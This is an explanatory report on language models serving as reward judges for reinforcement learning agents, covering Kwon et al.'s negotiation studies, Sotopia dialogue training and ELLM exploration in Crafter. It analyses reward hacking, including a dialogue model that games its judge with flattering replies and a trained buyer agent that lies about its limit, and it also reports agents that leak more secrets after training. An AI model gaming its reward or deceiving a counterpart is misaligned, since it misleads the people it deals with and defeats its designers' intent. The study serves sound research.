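# Language models as reward signals for reinforcement learning agents

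## What does it mean for a language model to supply the reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a number called the reward. Usually a person writes the rule that produces this number, or a game provides it as a score. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also taken it from large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. The model receives a description of what the agent did, and software turns the model's answer into the reward. This report calls a language model in this role the judge. Using a judge lets users state what they want in words instead of code, but the agent may learn behavior that earns good answers from the judge and isn't what the user had in mind.

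### The reinforcement learning loop

Farama's *Door Key*, a documentation page for the MiniGrid collection of research environments, describes a grid in which an agent has to pick up a key, use it to unlock a door and walk to a green square. At each step the agent receives an observation, here a 7-by-7 patch of tiles, and picks an action. Five of the seven available actions matter in this task: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a reward. The record of observations and actions from one attempt is called a trajectory. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from observations, typically a neural network, and learning means adjusting the policy so that later attempts receive more reward.

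"More" refers to the rewards of the whole attempt, with later ones counting for less. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the return from step t onward is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so dawdling costs a little. The formula also hints at why learning is slow. The action that made success possible may lie dozens of steps before the reward, and the algorithm has to work out which of the many actions in between deserve the credit.

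### Why the reward is hard to write

In the room, the agent gets no reward for finding the key or opening the door. It receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed) if it reaches the green square, and 0 if it fails. In the 8-by-8 version, which allows 640 steps, the reward is 0.91 for success at step 64 and 0.55 for success at step 320. Rewards that arrive rarely, often only when the whole task is done, are called sparse. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) explain that a reward of 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise is simple to write and true to the goal, but gives the learning algorithm almost nothing to work with. Until the agent completes the whole sequence by chance, every attempt scores 0, so the algorithm can't tell which attempts were better. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse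 Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) tried a standard algorithm on the room, and it failed to learn.

The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the designer adds to the environment's reward, or uses in place of it, to guide exploration. When the two are added, the agent maximizes r + β × r_int, where β is the weight of the intrinsic reward. Many intrinsic rewards reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. This works in small worlds, but in larger ones, as Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, most novelty is useless, such as the endless new images on a noisy television or the many ways of arranging the furniture in a house.

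A person can instead write the extra rewards by hand, such as a bonus for picking up the key. But if the agent can also drop the key and every pickup earns the bonus, an agent that lifts and drops the key until time runs out may score higher than one that leaves the room. The bonus is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designer wants. Lifting and dropping the key to collect it repeatedly is reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward through behavior that defeats the purpose of the reward.

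*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. If the agent may follow any policy, including policies that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, two different reward functions meet this condition only when one of them is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. So practically every useful proxy is hackable in principle. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes clear that this establishes only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, not whether a given training run will end badly. Careful design lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a proxy can track the true reward well under ordinary behavior and then stop tracking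 it once the agent optimizes the proxy hard.

Some goals are hard to write as a formula. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that negotiates salaries. A working mother fighting for a livable wage may want it to be stubborn, while a new hire who hopes to get along with the company may want it to be versatile. There is no obvious equation for "versatile", and a reward that balances several aims is especially easy to get wrong. The traditional alternative is to have people demonstrate or label the behavior they want, then fit a reward to that data. This takes many demonstrations or labels, and a user with different aims needs a new set.

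### From an event to a number

Kwon and colleagues described a general procedure for using a language model instead. Software assembles a prompt from four pieces of text: a description of the task, the user's objective (stated outright or shown through a few examples), a description of what the agent did, and a question about whether the behavior meets the objective. For the room with the key, the third piece might be "the agent picked up the key" and the fourth might be "does this help the agent reach the green square?" One small program turns states and actions into text for the prompt, and another turns the model's answer into a number, for instance 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rest of the learning process is unchanged, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the number.

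A caption is the text that describes an observation or event. Some environments produce captions themselves. NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use as a hard test, prints a message on roughly 10% to 20% of its screens, and *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) passed those messages directly to the judge. A simulator can also generate captions from its internal state. In the physical world, captions would have to come from a separate captioning or object-detection model, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Such models make mistakes. A text-only judge receives only the caption, so if the caption places the agent at the door but omits whether it holds the key, even a perfect judge cannot determine whether it does. Judges that accept images avoid this gap, though they can misread an image.

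Quadros and colleagues built the whole pipeline for the key-and-door room. After every action, their program lists the objects in the agent's view, states the mission, and prompts Llama 3.2, a freely available language model, to rate from 0 to 10 how much the new state helps. It stores each answer to avoid running the same prompt twice. The agent's reward is the environment reward plus a weighted novelty bonus and the model's weighted rating. Quadros and colleagues report that combining the bonus and the rating worked better than using either alone. Their learning curves support this less clearly. Of three runs with only the novelty bonus, one reached average rewards near 0.7, one stayed near zero and one ended up between 0.2 and 0.4. With the rating added, two runs reached 0.3 to 0.5 and one stayed below 0.2. Three runs with that much spread are too few to tell whether the rating helped,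 so the experiment is mainly useful for showing how the mechanism works.

### Four ways to extract a reward

A rating is one of several things researchers can ask a language model for. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compares four kinds of request, and most work in the area uses some version of them.

The judge can give a direct verdict or score on a single event or trajectory, which becomes the reward. Kwon and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer. In one version of their method, Zheng and colleagues had the judge mark each caption as "helpful" or "unhelpful" for making progress. Other prompts ask for a number on a scale.

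In a comparison, the judge receives two events and picks the one that shows more progress, or declares a tie. The resulting preference label ranks the events but gives neither a value that could serve as a reward, so researchers collect many labels and train a smaller network, the reward model, to give higher values to the events the judge tends to prefer. The reward model can then score every step with little compute. In a grid world with a key, a door and a goal, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues found that such a reward model gave high values to picking up the key and opening the door. An agent learning from it reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps that a similar agent needed with a reward of 1 at the goal. This demonstration covers only one very simple world, but it shows how a judge can help. Language models learn from text by people who have read about keys and doors,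 so an agent trained with their judgments doesn't need to discover by accident that the two go together.

A language model can also suggest goals for the agent to pursue. It gets a caption of the current situation and proposes things worth doing, and the agent earns reward when something it does matches a proposal. Du and colleagues do the matching with embeddings, lists of numbers that a second, smaller language model assigns to sentences so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If the caption of what just happened is close enough to a suggested goal, the agent receives a reward proportional to the similarity. Matching also works with goals written by people. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) compares camera images of a robot with a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open" and lowers the score for images that still resemble the starting scene.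 The calculation takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, fast enough to run at every step.

Finally, the language model can write reward code. *Eureka* (2023) prompts the model to act as a reward engineer and write a function that computes the reward from the environment's variables. During training, this function produces the rewards and no language model judges the agent's behavior, so reward code serves here only as a point of comparison. The code takes little compute to run and a person can inspect it, but it needs variables to compute with. When Klissarov and colleagues tested reward code on robot-arm tasks where the only input was camera images, the success rate was 0% when the model had no expert demonstration to work from and 79% when it had one. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a hybrid method called ProgressCounts,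 in which the model writes code that estimates only how far the agent has advanced toward its objective.

### How this differs from training a chatbot

Most readers will know the phrase "AI feedback" from chatbots, where one model writes a reply, another model (or a person) rates it, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The rated output is text, and no outside world changes in response to it, a difference from classical reinforcement learning that *Thinking Machines* (2025) stresses. An agent in the key-and-door room does change its surroundings. Its early moves determine what it can do later, and a wrong reward at step 10 can send it to a part of the room where nothing useful happens for the next 600 steps. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates the two kinds of work by purpose. One branch of the survey covers work that uses reinforcement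 learning to improve a language model at language tasks. Another covers work in which a language model helps to train a separate agent for a task that is not inherently about language, and judges belong there. The distinction is less clear when the agent is itself a language model that operates a web browser. Its clicks have consequences outside the conversation, so this case is more like the room than the chatbot.

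### History up to 2023

Using a language model to supply rewards combines older ideas. By the late 1990s, researchers were designing extra rewards to speed up learning. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents on reward models fitted to human comparisons, and in 2019 Goyal, Niekum and Mooney used written instructions to shape rewards in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2022 Choi and colleagues prompted a language model to classify states as safe or unsafe and built rewards from the answers. Other methods followed in 2023. Kwon and colleagues turned GPT-3's verdicts into rewards, Du and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching goals that a language model suggested, *Motif* built rewards for NetHack from a language model's comparisons, and *Eureka* had a model write reward code.

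### Right labels and right behavior

Labeling accuracy is how often the judge's reward matches the reward that the user's true objective would give. The accuracy of the trained agent is how often its behavior meets that objective. The user cares about the agent's accuracy, which labeling accuracy predicts only loosely.

Kwon and colleagues measured both the accuracy of the judge's labels and the performance of the agents trained on them. In one experiment, the judge read the four possible outcomes of a two-player game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and named those that satisfied a principle like equality or greatest total welfare. Average labeling accuracy was 0.61, yet the trained agents scored 0.88. Several outcomes may satisfy the principle and the agent needs to find only one, so a judge that misses some correct answers can still train a correct agent. In their longer negotiation task,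 the labels scored 0.90 and the agents 0.80. The judge was a version of GPT-3, now several generations old. Current models would presumably label better, but label accuracy would still be a different measure from agent performance.

The direction of the judge's errors also matters. A false positive is a failed or unwanted behavior that the judge rewards as a success, and a false negative is a successful or wanted behavior that it fails to reward. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) deliberately corrupted a correct reward in each direction at various rates, and false positives damaged learning much more than false negatives. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found the same with rewards meant to imitate the errors of vision-language models. The intuition is that after a false negative the agent can still earn the reward on another attempt,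 whereas a false positive teaches it to repeat the wrong behavior. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, and picking up the tool already earns most of the reward, the agent has little reason to fix the machine. In Montezuma's Revenge, Huang and colleagues saw agents settle on the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in a particular direction, instead of the harder, well-timed actions the game requires.

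Even this rule has exceptions. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that some wrong rewards do no harm in training language models and that some help. An error on an output that the model almost never produces has next to no effect. If a mediocre output starts out more likely than the best one, training can stall near it for an arbitrarily long time, so a reward that scores it too low may speed up training. The proofs concern single complete outputs under simplified conditions, and it is unclear how far they apply to agents that act over hundreds of steps. If they do apply, generous partial credit for holding the key could keep an agent from ever trying the door.

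Checking either measure requires knowing the true objective. In ordinary use, people consult a judge because nobody has that objective in a form a computer can apply. Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by writing the objectives themselves and hiding the definitions from the judge.

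## Can a language model judge behavior against a user's stated goal?

In the 2023 study by Kwon and colleagues, the user states a goal once, before training starts, and a language model then judges whether the agent's behavior meets it. Kwon and colleagues used the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 with no extra training, guiding it only through the prompt. They tested the method on three tasks: a game about splitting money, a set of small two-player games, and a negotiation over books, hats and balls.

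### From a negotiation to a yes or no

In the negotiation task, the prompt expresses the user's goal through three sample negotiations. Each sample ends with a question (did Alice, the agent, negotiate in this style?), a yes or no, and a short explanation. The rest of the prompt consists of the task description, a transcript of the negotiation the agent has just finished, and the same question about that transcript. The agent's reward is 1 if the language model answers "Yes" and 0 if it answers "No". In the rare cases where the reply contains neither, the software skips the episode.

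The language model judges a negotiation only after it ends, so the agent may make dozens of moves before it gets any reward. Because Kwon and colleagues had a limited budget for GPT-3 queries, they collected the model's answers for the two simpler tasks in advance and looked them up while the agent trained. That works for 50 proposed splits of money or four outcomes of a game, but not for a negotiation, where almost every attempt produces a new transcript.

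### One example with an explanation

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject splits they find unfair, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer. Kwon and colleagues trained agents to respond on behalf of five imaginary users. Two reject any share below a set percentage (30% or 60%), two reject unfair splits that pay them less than a set amount ($10 or $100), and one rejects everything except an even split. The prompt never stated the user's rule, so the language model had to infer it from examples.

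A small neural network was trained on the same examples for comparison. With ten examples and no explanations, the network and the judge did about equally well, which isn't surprising when the task is to find a cutoff. With a single example, the network got much worse, but the judge stayed accurate as long as the example came with a short explanation of the verdict. Without the explanation, the judge's labeling accuracy fell by 32 percentage points on average, and the accuracy of the trained agents fell by 29. One split and one verdict are compatible with many cutoffs, and a sentence of reasoning rules most of them out. The network couldn't use that sentence because it took only numbers as input. The result is mainly evidence that a judge can learn from an explanation, which most people can give more easily than a data set.

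### How an agent can be more accurate than its labels

Some goals already have a name, and for these a user may not need examples. Kwon and colleagues tested four in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes, games with four possible outcomes each:

- Total welfare: the two players' rewards add up to as much as possible.
- Equality: both players get the same.
- Rawlsian fairness: the worse-off player gets as much as possible.
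- Pareto-optimality: neither player could get more without the other getting less.

The prompt listed the outcomes with their payoffs and asked which of them met the goal. GPT-3 defined three of the goals correctly and Rawlsian fairness only in part. Even with a correct definition, it sometimes picked the wrong outcomes. When the prompt left out the goal, labeling accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.19, which is close to guessing. (It also dropped for most goals when the payoffs appeared in an unfamiliar arrangement.)

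The version of Chicken in the prompts shows how the agents could still score 0.88. The two players' payoffs are 2 and 2 for outcome A, 1 and 3 for B, 3 and 1 for C, and 0 and 0 for D. If the goal is equality, A and D are both correct. A judge that marks only A as correct misses half the right answers, but an agent that tries all four outcomes is rewarded only for A, so it settles there and is right every time. If the judge marks A and B as correct instead, the agent gets the same reward for either and may settle on B, which is wrong. Agents reached 100% for total welfare and equality and 75% for the other two goals.

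Outcome D also shows that a correct label can be unhelpful. It meets the definition of equality, and an agent that chose it would count as a success, but few people who ask for equality want both sides to end up with nothing.

This task is a weak test of how well agents learn from a judge, because the agent had almost nothing to learn. It picked the outcome for both players at once, so it faced no opponent, and it had 500 steps to try four options. The labeling accuracy may also be slightly inflated, since Kwon and colleagues tuned the prompt's wording on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four games in the test.

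### Negotiating in a chosen style

Deal or No Deal is harder. Alice, the agent, and Bob, a fixed program, have to divide a few books, hats and balls. They value the items differently, and neither knows how many points each item is worth to the other. If they can't agree, both get 0 points. They bargain through five coded moves, such as "propose" and "insist", instead of full sentences. Alice first learns to imitate human negotiators and then trains on the judge's rewards.

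Kwon and colleagues tested four styles, again without showing the judge the definitions. Alice is versatile if she never makes the same proposal twice, stubborn if she keeps repeating the same one, competitive if she ends with more points than Bob, and a push-over if she ends with fewer. The judge worked from three examples of each style, each with an explanation, and the small network would have needed hundreds more examples to match it.

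| Task | Labels: judge | Labels: baseline | Agents: judge | Agents: baseline | Agents: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.0 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

The baseline in the matrix games is the same judge without a stated goal. In the other two tasks it is the small network.

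The agents' play reflected their styles. Competitive agents finished 2.9 points ahead of Bob on average, and push-overs finished about 3 points behind. Within a negotiation, 99% of the versatile agents' moves were unique, compared with 52% for the stubborn agents. The stubborn agents also closed fewer deals, reaching one 82% of the time, compared with 98% for the versatile agents.

Agents trained on the true definitions scored only 0.84, so using the judge lowered the score by about 4 points. For the competitive style, agents trained on the true reward failed to reach a deal more often than those trained on the judge's labels, which left both sides with 0 and Alice without a win. An agent trained on near-perfect labels can therefore score higher than one trained on the true reward, but this reflects quirks of training and doesn't mean the judge's labels were more accurate.

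Fairly accurate labels can also be almost useless for training. For the versatile style, the small network labeled about as accurately as the judge by answering "no" 96% of the time, because about 70% of the negotiations weren't versatile. Such labels provide a very sparse reward, and agents trained on them did much worse than agents trained on the judge's labels. Agent accuracy also fell more than labeling accuracy when Kwon and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with the far smaller GPT-2, by 49 points compared with 15. Rewording the prompt did less damage, except when the explanations changed.

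### A pilot with ten people

A pilot study came closer to ordinary use because it had no predefined right answers. Kwon and colleagues asked ten people to pick a negotiating style, either one of the four or one of their own, such as "polite", "considerate" or "ambitious". Each person chose three of ten sample negotiations and marked whether Alice showed the style in each, with a short explanation. One agent was trained with these answers in the judge's prompt, and a second with every yes and no reversed. The participants then rated both agents on ten new negotiations, from 1 (least aligned with their style) to 5. The first agent averaged 3.72 and the second 1.56.

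A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance, even with ten people (p < 0.001), so three explained examples were enough to move the agent toward the style a person meant. That doesn't establish that the agent was good at the style, because scoring higher than the opposite style is about the easiest test to pass. An agent trained only to collect points might have scored a 3 without any judge, and the study didn't include one for comparison. Ten people spread over so many styles are also too few to show which styles a judge handles well.

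### From coded moves to conversation

Recent work has moved on to agents that are language models themselves and talk in full sentences. Much of it uses Sotopia, an environment in which two language models play characters with private goals, such as persuading a friend to watch a comedy. A single verdict at the end is a poor guide here, since a conversation can fail in spite of several good remarks. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rate how much every utterance contributed. The reward for utterance t is

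r_t = G × A_t

where G is the score of the whole conversation and A_t, between 0 and 1, is the contribution of that utterance. They did this separately for reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge, put the three on a common scale and averaged them. A reward model then learned to predict the average from the conversation so far, so that it could score utterances during training.

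The trained agents did much better when GPT-4o rated each utterance using the whole conversation instead of only the preceding dialogue. In the 14 hardest scenarios, ratings based on the whole conversation produced agents that scored 7.81 out of 10 for reaching their goals. Ratings based on only the preceding dialogue produced agents that scored 6.69, slightly less than the 6.76 they had scored before reinforcement learning. Later dialogue may reveal that a remark that seemed clever at the time annoyed the other person.

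GPT-4o also produced those test scores, so the agents might simply have learned what GPT-4o rates highly. Yu and colleagues argue that they didn't, because the gains held up with four other language models as graders and with five different conversation partners. Their human ratings support this only in part. When they added relationship and knowledge to a reward based on the goal alone, GPT-4o's score for goal completion rose from 7.21 to 7.81, while the human score rose from 5.80 to 5.89. The human scores came from four in-house annotators and 28 conversations per method, so the 0.09 difference may well be noise. The agreement among the language models doesn't settle the question, because they may share the same errors.

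The agents also got worse at keeping secrets, which the reward left out. Sotopia grades secret keeping from −10, for revealing a critical secret, to 0. Over all 90 scenarios, the average fell from −0.09 to −0.61 after reinforcement learning. This is a small change on that scale, but an agent that negotiates for someone should not reveal more secrets as it becomes more successful.

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to yes-or-no questions but uses many more of them. After each turn, the judge writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six aspects of the reply, including progress toward the goal and handling of the other person's feelings. Each aspect's score is the share of its criteria that the reply passes. The judge also weights the aspects, giving more weight to rapport early in the conversation and more to the goal in the middle. At the last turn, the reward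 also includes a verdict on the outcome. Across four benchmarks and four small models, the trained agents achieved their goals more often than the untrained versions, by an average of 9.2 percentage points.

In one of their scenarios, Ethan has to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without spoiling the mood. The untrained agent, playing Ethan, politely agrees with everything, and it is Benjamin who suggests a one-minute limit. The judge scores this 0 because the solution didn't come from Ethan. The trained agent suggests a timer, accepts Benjamin's offer of ninety seconds and gets him to stick to it, and the judge scores this 1. Code that only checked whether the two had agreed on a time limit would have passed both agents.

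Wang and colleagues compared the judge with human raters on 100 dialogues. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.93 for goal achievement and 0.82 for individual turns. This strong agreement with humans is better evidence than agreement with a second language model would be. But the trained agents still compromise too readily, even though the judge is prompted not to confuse the other person's approval with progress toward the goal.

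Other groups have tried different safeguards. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes a method that rewards some turns for progress toward the goal and others for following a plan, so that agents don't just learn stock phrases that tend to succeed. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), GPT-4o-mini supplies the training rewards, and failed negotiations earn zero. As a check, GPT-5.2 graded a sample of 100 dialogues and generally gave higher scores to those that GPT-4o-mini had scored higher.

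Judge rewards for conversation can also fail completely. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a model to continue everyday conversations as a person would. The judge compared each reply with what the person had said and scored it for similar meaning and complete information. The scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 for the version of the model that reasoned before answering. Human raters choosing between the model's reply and the real one preferred the model's 36.5% of the time before training and never afterwards. The model had learned to write long, overly accommodating replies full of needless affirmations, which met the judge's criteria. The judge was a small model with 3 billion parameters, the same one that was being trained, and a stronger judge might have remained reliable for longer. But *Echo-N1* (2025) reports that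 even leading models did poorly at recognizing humanlike conversation when used as judges without special training.

### When the outcome can be checked

Because Gandhi and colleagues had the real replies, they could train the model directly to make those replies more probable instead of using the judge. Raters then preferred the model's answers to the real ones almost half the time, about as often as they would prefer a perfect imitation.

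Haggling over a price also leaves a result that a program can check. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to buy products from a seller played by another language model. After a deal at price P, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost, and neither side knows the other's figure. Walking away earns 0, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with −1. One product was a cologne with a list price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24. Before training, the model offered $50, then gave away its limit and paid the full $56, for a reward of 0. After training it opened at $10 and closed at $30, for a reward of 0.79.

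On 128 products that the model hadn't trained on, the average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.40 as a buyer. The trained model first learned to open with very low offers, then went through a stretch in which sellers kept refusing and many negotiations ended without a deal. Next it made more moderate offers, then became aggressive again but kept the seller talking, with deals in about 90% of cases. It learned this from prices alone, without anyone labeling arguments as good or bad.

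In the transcript of the cologne deal, the buyer told the seller at $30, "I can go no higher," though its private notes from the same turn describe $35 as still within its $56 budget. Liu and colleagues present the line as skilled persuasion, but it is also false, and the reward is the same whether the buyer gets its price with a good argument or with a lie. They also tested the buyer on a seller instructed to beg and sound desperate, and it still captured far more of the available savings than GPT-5.4 did. Such firmness is useful against a manipulative seller, but the reward formula has no term for a seller who really is desperate. Many users would be happy with a buyer like this, though some would be ashamed of how it bargains.

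Checkable rewards have practical limits as well. The formula needs the seller's cost. The researchers had this for every product in their data, but a real buyer would not know it. They also had to block any seller reply that went below cost, because otherwise the buyer could have learned to exploit the seller model's mistakes instead of bargaining.

So a judge isn't needed for the price, where it would only add errors, but it may be needed for how the agent gets that price. Catching the false "I can go no higher" requires comparing an English sentence with a number, which is easy for a language model and awkward for a fixed rule. The two kinds of reward can also be combined. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) describes a price-negotiation agent trained on a mixture of rewards. Human experts judged it better than agents trained with standard methods, and it also improved real customer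 conversations.

By this standard, the four negotiating styles that Kwon and colleagues defined didn't need a language model judge. A few lines of code can count repeated proposals or compare two scores, which is how they could measure the judge's accuracy. A judge is easier to justify for styles like "polite" or "considerate", which their participants came up with and nobody had defined in code. For those styles, the only way to check the judge's accuracy is to ask the people who wanted them.

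## Can a language model choose what an agent should explore?

The judge could check whether the negotiating agents met a user's goal. Many agents have to learn useful skills before anyone gives them a task, so something else has to determine which behavior earns reward. Du and colleagues used goals suggested by a large language model (LLM) to decide what to reward, in a method called ELLM (Exploring with LLMs).

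### Why novelty isn't enough

Researchers usually train an agent without a task by giving it a novelty bonus. Du and colleagues compared ELLM with two well-known bonuses of this kind. Random network distillation (RND) trains a network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is largest in situations the agent has rarely met, so it can serve as a reward for novelty. Active pre-training (APT) rewards the agent when its current state is far from the most similar states in a sample of its past states.

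Both bonuses measure only how unfamiliar a situation is. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes two ways such rewards go wrong. An agent rewarded for visiting rare states eventually visits all states about equally often, and its learning stagnates. An agent rewarded for whatever it predicts badly gets the same reward for things it could still learn as for things that are random.

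A large world can offer an agent many new but useless things to do, as in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and defeating a zombie, and many require others first. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts up to eight levels of prerequisites, with collecting a diamond at the deepest. The original game has a single "do" action that attacks a zombie or eats a plant, depending on which the agent faces. Du and colleagues replaced it with explicit verb-noun pairs, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260. The agent could now try to drink a furnace, and a bonus for doing something new is as large for that as for chopping down a tree.

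### One step of ELLM

In ELLM, a program uses the simulator's internal state to write a caption describing what the agent sees and carries and whether it is hungry or hurt. The prompt contains this caption, a list of permitted verbs, two sample scenes with suitable answers, and a question about what to do. Codex, an OpenAI model, responds with a list of goals. ELLM removes any goal the agent has already achieved in the current episode, or attempt at the game. Then the agent acts, and a second program writes a caption of the action.

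SentenceBERT, a smaller language model, supplies the embeddings, and the reward is the highest similarity between this caption and any remaining goal, provided it exceeds a threshold T:

r_t = max_i cos(E(c_t), E(g_i)) if this is greater than T, otherwise 0

Here c_t is the caption of what the agent just did, g_i is one of the remaining goals and E gives the embedding of a text. The cosine similarity of two vectors, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), is 1 when they point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows.

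Suppose the agent carries a plant and there is water, grass and a cow nearby. The model suggests "drink water", "chop grass", "attack cow" and "place plant". The agent already drank earlier in the episode, so ELLM removes the first goal. The agent attacks the cow, and the caption reads "attack cow". This matches a suggestion exactly, so the similarity and the reward are both 1. ELLM then removes that goal too. If the agent attacks the cow again, the closest remaining goal might have a similarity of 0.4, and with a threshold of 0.5 the agent gets no reward. When Du and colleagues allowed repeated rewards for the same goal, the agents only learned to repeat a few easy goals.

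Querying the model at every step would be slow and expensive. Du and colleagues estimate that queries alone would take 27 hours in a run of 5 million steps, so they stored the answers and reused them across runs.

### What the agents did in Crafter

Du and colleagues sorted all the goals the model suggested, and all those that earned the agent a reward, into four groups. They tried a second prompt with longer instructions and only two sample goals.

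| Kind of goal | Example | Suggested | Rewarded | Suggested, second prompt | Rewarded, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Ignores the context | Make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Defies common sense | Mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Impossible in Crafter | Place lava | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

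Almost a third of the rewarded goals defied common sense because ELLM rewards attempts. The caption comes from the name of the action, so a goal counts as achieved if the agent tries the action in front of the right object, even if nothing happens. The game has no action for placing lava, so a suggestion to do that can never earn a reward. Most goals that ignore the context also go unrewarded, since an agent can't face water when there is none. But an agent can earn the reward for "mine grass" at any patch of grass. For the same reason, ELLM occasionally rewarded agents for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe.

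Even so, ELLM agents unlocked about 6 achievements per episode without any reward from the game itself. Agents trained with an oracle that rewarded every sensible goal available at each moment unlocked 9, and those trained with RND, APT or a simpler novelty reward unlocked fewer than 3. Like ELLM, the simpler novelty reward credited each goal once per episode, but it credited every combination of verb and noun that the agent tried in front of the right object, including drinking a tree. ELLM's advantage over this reward must therefore come mostly from the language model's choice of goals.

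Of the 15 different good goals the model suggested, 7 were in the prompt's sample answers, so some of its good judgment came from the prompt. The second prompt revealed less, and the share of good suggestions fell by almost half, but the agents explored about as well as before. Du and colleagues treat this as a preliminary result, but it's another case in which the accuracy of the labels poorly predicts what the agent learns. Rewarding each goal only once per episode probably helps, because it limits the reward an agent can get from mining grass.

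The point of exploring is to do better on later tasks. Du and colleagues tested seven such tasks, from placing a crafting table to planting two plants in a row. Continuing to train the ELLM agents on a new task worked badly, and many forgot even how to move around usefully. Training a new agent that took half of its exploratory actions from the old one worked better. With this approach, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks, although results varied widely between runs.

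### Tidying a house

Housekeep is a simulator in which a robot has to put misplaced household objects where they belong. Du and colleagues used four scenes, each with one room and five misplaced objects. They asked the model a yes-or-no question about every pairing of an object with a place, such as whether a vase belongs in the kitchen sink, instead of letting it suggest goals freely. The robot earned reward for picking up an object that wasn't in an approved place and for putting it in one.

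The model correctly rejected 88% to 94% of wrong placements. It accepted 85.7%, 87.5%, 50% and 66.7% of correct placements in the four rooms, measured against answers collected from people, some of which are debatable. Each object has only a few correct places, so rejecting one removes a large share of the useful rewards.

ELLM agents put more objects in the right place than the comparison agents in three of the four rooms. They did much better in the first two rooms, where the labels were most accurate. More accurate labels may have led to better exploration, but the rooms also contained different objects and may have differed in difficulty. Four rooms are too few to separate the two explanations.

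### Missing goals and false successes

In Crafter, the language model's suggested goals never included making a wood pickaxe. An agent needs one to mine stone, and it needs stone tools to mine iron and eventually reach diamonds. ELLM therefore gave no reward for making the pickaxe, though much of the game depends on it. An agent can usually earn a missed reward on another attempt, but not if the model's suggestions always omit that goal. Du and colleagues suggest that adding a novelty bonus, or listing the agent's past achievements in the prompt, might help.

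The captions are another source of error. In most of the experiments they came straight from the simulator and were always correct about what the agent had attempted. Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. The descriptions were full sentences, so the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5 to allow for differences in wording. On average, 11% of real achievements then went unrewarded. Chopping grass was never rewarded, because people had described its result, collecting a sapling, and that description no longer resembled the goal.

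False positives were more common. When the agent chopped a tree, it was also likely to get the reward for chopping grass, because sentences that share words tend to have similar embeddings. Agents trained with this captioner unlocked fewer achievements but still explored fairly well. Du and colleagues call the method robust to such errors, though they ran this test only three times.

### Measuring what the agent can learn

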